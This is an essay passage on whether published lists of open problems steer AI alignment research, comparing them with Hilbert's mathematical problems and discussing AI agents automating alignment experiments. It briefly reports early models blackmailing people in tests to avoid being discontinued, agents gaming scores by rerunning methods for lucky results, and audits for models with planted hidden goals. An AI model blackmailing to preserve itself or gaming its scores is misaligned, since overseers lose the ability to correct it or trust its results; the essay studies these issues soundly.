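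Neel Nanda wrote *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* for beginners. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a neural network's internal numbers, what procedure the network is following. The list is a series of posts, which Nanda began publishing in late 2022, and it covers nine categories. One problem is to reverse engineer a tiny network that adds five-digit numbers. Nanda rated each problem from A to D. A beginner with some preparation might finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks, a C problem could occupy an intern for two or three months, and a D problem is ambitious and only roughly defined. He also gave advice, software and reading for each category, and promoted the series in a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, which he called "in part an ad" for it.

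Nanda's ratings gave readers some of what Erdős's prizes did, and like Erdős he tried to match problems to people. He chose problems he thought beginners could most easily make progress on, and such a list ages quickly. In July 2024 he added a note calling it "fairly out of date" and withdrew his recommendation. He pointed out that it does not discuss sparse autoencoders (networks trained to break down another network's internal activity into simpler features), which had become one of the areas he found most interesting.

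The next lists were group efforts. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, which Usman Anwar and many colleagues published in 2024, sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. Its three parts cover the scientific understanding of the models, methods for developing and deploying them, and their effects on society. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has 29 authors from companies, universities and non-profit groups, including Nanda. It covers improving methods, applying them to particular goals, and social and technical challenges for the field.

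Many of the field's specialists wrote that paper, so it is a good guide to what the field thought important in January 2025. But they were presumably already working on many of the problems they chose, which makes the paper a poor test of whether a list can redirect researchers. The same is true of the Singapore Consensus, in which more than 100 participants from several countries, including the United States and China, agreed on research priorities in 2025. They divided the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Funders and governments may find such an agreement more useful than researchers do.

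Anthropic has explained more clearly whom its list is for. In *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025), its alignment team reports often meeting AI researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks but struggle to find suitable technical work. A list would give these researchers information as well as prestige. They already want to enter the field, so it might change what they do without increasing their number.

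### Growth in safety papers

Several counts of AI safety papers seem at first to support the idea that the 2016 list mattered. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the number published each year had grown at an increasing rate since 2016. They assume the spread of deep learning was part of the cause.

Other studies make the timing weaker evidence of the list's influence. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) dates a significant rise in research activity to 2015, the year before the list. Around that time, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out (2014), thousands of people signed an open letter on research priorities (2015), and the Future of Life Institute started a grant programme that supported Christiano's work on *Concrete Problems*. AI research as a whole was also expanding. *Horizontal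 and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that publication sped up markedly after 2015 in all five subfields it compares. One would therefore expect safety papers to increase after 2016 with or without the list.

The review's sampling also favours the conclusion that the list was important. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found 2,666 papers through database searches and another 117 by following the links from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems*. Some papers may therefore be in the sample because they cite the list. The bias is probably small, since the 117 papers were only 4% of the initial set.

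The topics also don't line up neatly with the list's. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk, and the largest group is about noise and outliers in data. That overlaps with distributional shift, but statisticians would have been writing such papers anyway. The third largest is called "system misspecification", which sounds like reward hacking, but its two most-cited examples are about making models forget some of their training data. One of the leading papers in the smallest group, "undesirable behavior", is about corrigibility (whether a system will let people correct it), a subject from MIRI's agenda. The group's small share may understate MIRI's influence, because the review left out the online forums where much of that work appears.

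Citation counts have similar limits. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) studies who writes papers with whom instead, because citations are "imperfect signals of intellectual reception". Only 22% of the authors in its data set had contributed to more than one paper. If four out of five people who publish on a subject do so only once, a paper on a listed problem is weak evidence that its authors moved into the field.

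The table sets out the best evidence that anybody acted on each list, as distinct from citing it.

| List | Items | Evidence of action |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | 6 topics | Papers mostly by MIRI's own researchers |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | 5 problems | Later work by two of the authors, and people who told Amodei they were interested |
| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, 2021 | 4 areas | Not measured |
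| *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2022 | 200 problems | A sign-up sheet that nobody seems to have analysed |
| *Foundational Challenges*, 2024 | 18 challenges | Not measured |
| Sharkey and colleagues, 2025 | 3 groups of problems | Not measured |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A set of research directions | Not measured |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | 3 areas | Not measured |

The sign-up sheet is the most promising of these records. Jay Bailey, a reader of Nanda's series, made a spreadsheet of all the problems, where people working on one could leave their contact details if they wanted collaborators. If the entries and their dates survive, someone could check what these people had worked on before, whether they finished the problem they chose, and which of them went on to publish. The entries would miss anyone who worked alone, and Nanda's advice and software may have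 helped newcomers as much as the problems did. But most of those who signed up could probably still say what they would have done without the list.

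## How alignment lists differ from mathematical ones

Bailey's spreadsheet may show who took up one of Nanda's problems, but it would be harder to establish who solved one. Mathematicians agree that a proof settles a problem, whereas alignment researchers have no test that they all accept. Alignment lists also differ from Hilbert's in several other ways, some of which make a list more influential and some less.

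### Solved on a test

In research on weak-to-strong supervision, a weak AI model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future system more capable than they are. Researchers score a method by the fraction of the gap it closes between the weak model's performance and what the strong model would achieve if it learned from correct answers. For example, if the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly and the strong model would reach 80% by learning from correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 70% using the weak model's answers scores 0.5.

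According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. A list-maker might have marked the problem as solved at that point, although the copies' best method scored only 0.47 on coding tasks, which they had not worked on. The method also brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic notes that it tried only one idea there and scored it simply, so this failure is not conclusive.

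In a later, more successful attempt, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, August 2026). Sonnet 5's training closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. The score came from simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, so it too only measures performance on a test.

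Solving every item on an alignment list might still leave open whether an advanced system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can safely give such a system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it takes it. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere therefore rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and have to judge what the results imply. Unlike theorems with separate proofs, papers based on these judgments can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that ten papers suggest a system is safe, and that each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption.

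This difference weakens alignment lists. Honour seems to have been the main reward for solving a problem on a mathematical list, and it is hard to honour somebody for a solution that colleagues can reasonably dispute.

### Problems that nobody can state yet

Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if experts can reliably agree on whether somebody has done it, and "fuzzy" if they can't. Proving a theorem is crisp, and deciding what an experiment implies about future systems is fuzzy. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suspects that some alignment research is harder to evaluate than work in other sciences.

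Stating an alignment problem well is worth more than stating a mathematical one, but it also takes more work. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) describes a test in which investigators try to find the hidden goal of a specially trained model. Marks, who works at Anthropic, estimates that building the model took 8 to 12 months of one person's time, though he thinks another would now take 1.5 to 3 months. Hilbert wrote up all 23 of his problems in a few weeks. In alignment, the person who builds a usable test may deserve more credit for the work that follows than the person who first listed the problem.

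A list can also be premature. Few people worked on Hilbert's sixth problem until Grad made part of it precise, and an alignment list full of similarly imprecise problems might have little effect for years. When a field's problems are poorly formulated, a good list is therefore more valuable than it would otherwise be, though an ordinary one is less useful.

### Moving targets and a deadline

Primes have not changed since 1900, but AI systems change within months. OpenAI was rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by 19 November *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, discussed GPT-6.2 Astra. A problem with one generation of models can disappear before many people have read the list. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic recalls that most early models trained heavily by trial and error would blackmail people in tests to avoid being discontinued. His colleagues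 made some extra training data to address this, and the behaviour fell to essentially zero in their tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

More general problems last longer, but the tests for them go out of date instead. Reward hacking was one of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016, and one of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied ten years later. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 5% and 90%, and they note that researchers have to choose new benchmarks as models improve. Short-lived items make a list less influential if its author publishes it once, as Hilbert did, and favour a list that somebody keeps up to date, as Bloom does.

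Alignment problems may also have a deadline. The Riemann hypothesis has stayed open for the 126 years since Hilbert listed it, and the delay has done no obvious harm. In November 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quoted a warning from Anthropic's amended share-offering document that the company "may imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors of anything that might happen, so the warning is not a forecast. But if progress does speed up, a list that brings an answer forward by two years could determine whether the answer arrives in time. A deadline would make a list's influence more valuable, but it wouldn't make researchers more likely to follow the list, and those who need years to learn a new subject may be less likely to try.

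Solving the problems on a well-known alignment list could even do harm. If a company is holding back a powerful system until researchers solve them, doing so would bring the release forward and leave less time to notice dangers that are not on the list. Mathematics has no equivalent risk. This argument assumes that companies would wait for the listed problems to be solved, which competition may prevent.

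### A small field led by companies

Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett wrote the June 2026 post *PSA* after talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the AI safety community was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They said almost nobody was, though they later called their title unnecessarily provocative and added that much other safety work serves the same aim indirectly. In a subject with 50 researchers, a list that attracts five more increases the workforce by 10%, whereas five more number theorists would hardly be noticeable.

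People in a small field also know one another. Marks thinks alignment researchers defer to a few "thought leaders", who may be wrong, because the field has no agreed measures of progress. These leaders can tell colleagues directly what they think is important, as Hilbert did in Göttingen, so their published lists probably matter most to outsiders.

Weyl's "honors class" has no settled equivalent in alignment. Marks complains that the only feedback a project gets by default is how well people receive the finished paper. He suggests that a more practical reward would be seeing a tool used. If it clearly helped to find hidden flaws, his colleagues and other AI companies would probably use it to check new models before release. But that reward depends on what companies need, and they can also hire people to work on their own priorities. An outside list that ignores those priorities is likely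 to attract fewer people, even if its problems are good.

### Marks and Ngo

Marks's post contains the best argument that stated problems could matter more in alignment than in mathematics, although he compares alignment with other branches of machine learning. A researcher who wants to make AI systems run faster knows what to measure, but alignment researchers often can't explain what they are trying to do or whether it is working. Junior researchers don't know what to work on, and nobody can tell which approaches deserve more investment. He proposes having AI agents search for flaws that researchers have planted in test models, and measuring how much each new tool improves the agents' success rate. A good problem of this kind would give a newcomer a way to judge their progress as well as a topic, whereas a number theorist needs only the topic.

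Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, strongly disagreed in a reply under the post. He argued that the bigger a scientific advance is, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it should solve. He said that predicting which open questions in biology the theory of evolution would answer would have been about as hard as inventing the theory. He also thinks that newcomers ought to be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing, and that a bad measure is worse than none. Marks agreed about bad measures, but answered that Ngo had given no reason to think Marks's measure was bad, and that most of Ngo's argument applied to any concrete problem.

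Ngo assumes that lists steer people and worries that they will steer them badly. Two other replies give better reasons to expect lists to matter less. Ryan Greenblatt worried that test models may differ too much from dangerous ones, partly because current systems are bad at hiding their aims. Fabien Roger expected most methods to either fail or succeed almost completely on a given test model, so small improvements in a score would mean little. If progress on a stated problem is weak evidence of progress on the real one, experienced researchers have good reason to ignore the list and follow their own judgement or their employer's needs. A list would then mostly name work that companies were already doing, as several recent alignment lists seem to.

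Neither side has data on what researchers did, and the two arguments may be right about different people. Newcomers have no other guide and little earlier work to abandon, so a list probably influences them more than it would in mathematics. Established researchers at AI companies probably need a list less than mathematicians do, because they have private information about new systems and colleagues to discuss it with.

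### When research labour is cheap

AI agents could follow a problem list more closely than human researchers do. Chen and colleagues assigned teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce one alignment failure at a time, such as deception or flattering users. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, saw its score on several benchmarks and shared the result with the others, repeating this for up to 48 hours. In some runs the agents started with ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but these did not improve the results.

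The agents found a better method for all seven failures for which people had proposed methods, after 6.4 hours on average. This exaggerates their advantage, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The difference in cost is more important. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the computers that trained the models, while a researcher cost $150. People still chose the benchmarks, and therefore the problems. OpenAI's agents worked through the Clay Institute's open problems in a similar way, so in both fields a list with clear tests can now direct a large amount of work almost immediately.

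Items without a clear test may lose out. Suppose a laboratory divides 1,000 hours of research a month equally between problems with a test and problems without one. If it spends the money for the testable half on agents instead, it gets 18,750 hours of work on those problems, and the other problems' share of total hours falls from 50% to under 3%. The problems without a test would still get as many human hours as before, but a much smaller share of the results and probably of the attention. Alternatively, the laboratory could spend only a little on agents and move the researchers it frees to the problems without a test, which would then get more human effort.

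Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, thinks easier experiments make it more important to specify what the agents should measure. He counts designing benchmarks as conceptual work, which is harder to automate because nothing reliably signals progress. Leike is more hopeful. He says researchers have made progress measurable in several areas, and that in others they could write a scoring guide and refine it until it is hard for agents to cheat. But he also says his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite concentrating on them for much of the year. In its summary of Chen and colleagues' study, Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

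Scoring also encourages shortcuts. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method hoping for a lucky result, though none of the methods they reported came from cheating. The agents also explored a narrow range of ideas for reducing flattery, with 98% of their methods using one published technique. Even without cheating, a poor measure can mislead researchers. Cotton-Barratt points out that people may be better at training a system to be aligned than at measuring whether it is, in which case pursuing the best available score could give worse results than following their own judgement.

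Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to design measures eventually, and warn that a hidden flaw in a measure would spread to all the research that uses it. They also count choosing research directions among the tasks that people judge badly, so asking an AI system to write the list would not avoid the difficulty. Hilbert's mistakes in the twelfth problem may have delayed a few number theorists, but a similar mistake in a benchmark could misdirect thousands of hours of agents' work within days.

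### What carries over

Timing matters for alignment lists, as it does for mathematical ones. Thurston's questions did well because new methods could answer many of them, and alignment problems that agents can test in half an hour have the same advantage. Wording also matters in both fields. Fefferman's decision to allow an external force determined what counted as a solution for OpenAI's agents, and the choice of benchmarks did the same for Chen and colleagues' agents.

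An alignment list could also state conditions that a solution to each item must meet, so that a high score on one test would not be enough. Serre and Igusa could reject a candidate theory quickly because they knew from Weil's conjectures what the right one had to predict. Chen and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by checking each team's best methods on larger models and on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

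Matiyasevich's negative answer ended the search for the algorithm Hilbert asked for, whereas a failed alignment experiment rules out only one method on one system. Long-lived mistakes could also do more harm in alignment. Plemelj's flawed solution to the twenty-first problem stood for 81 years and did little damage outside mathematics, but a company that trusted a flawed alignment solution could release a dangerous system before anybody found the error.
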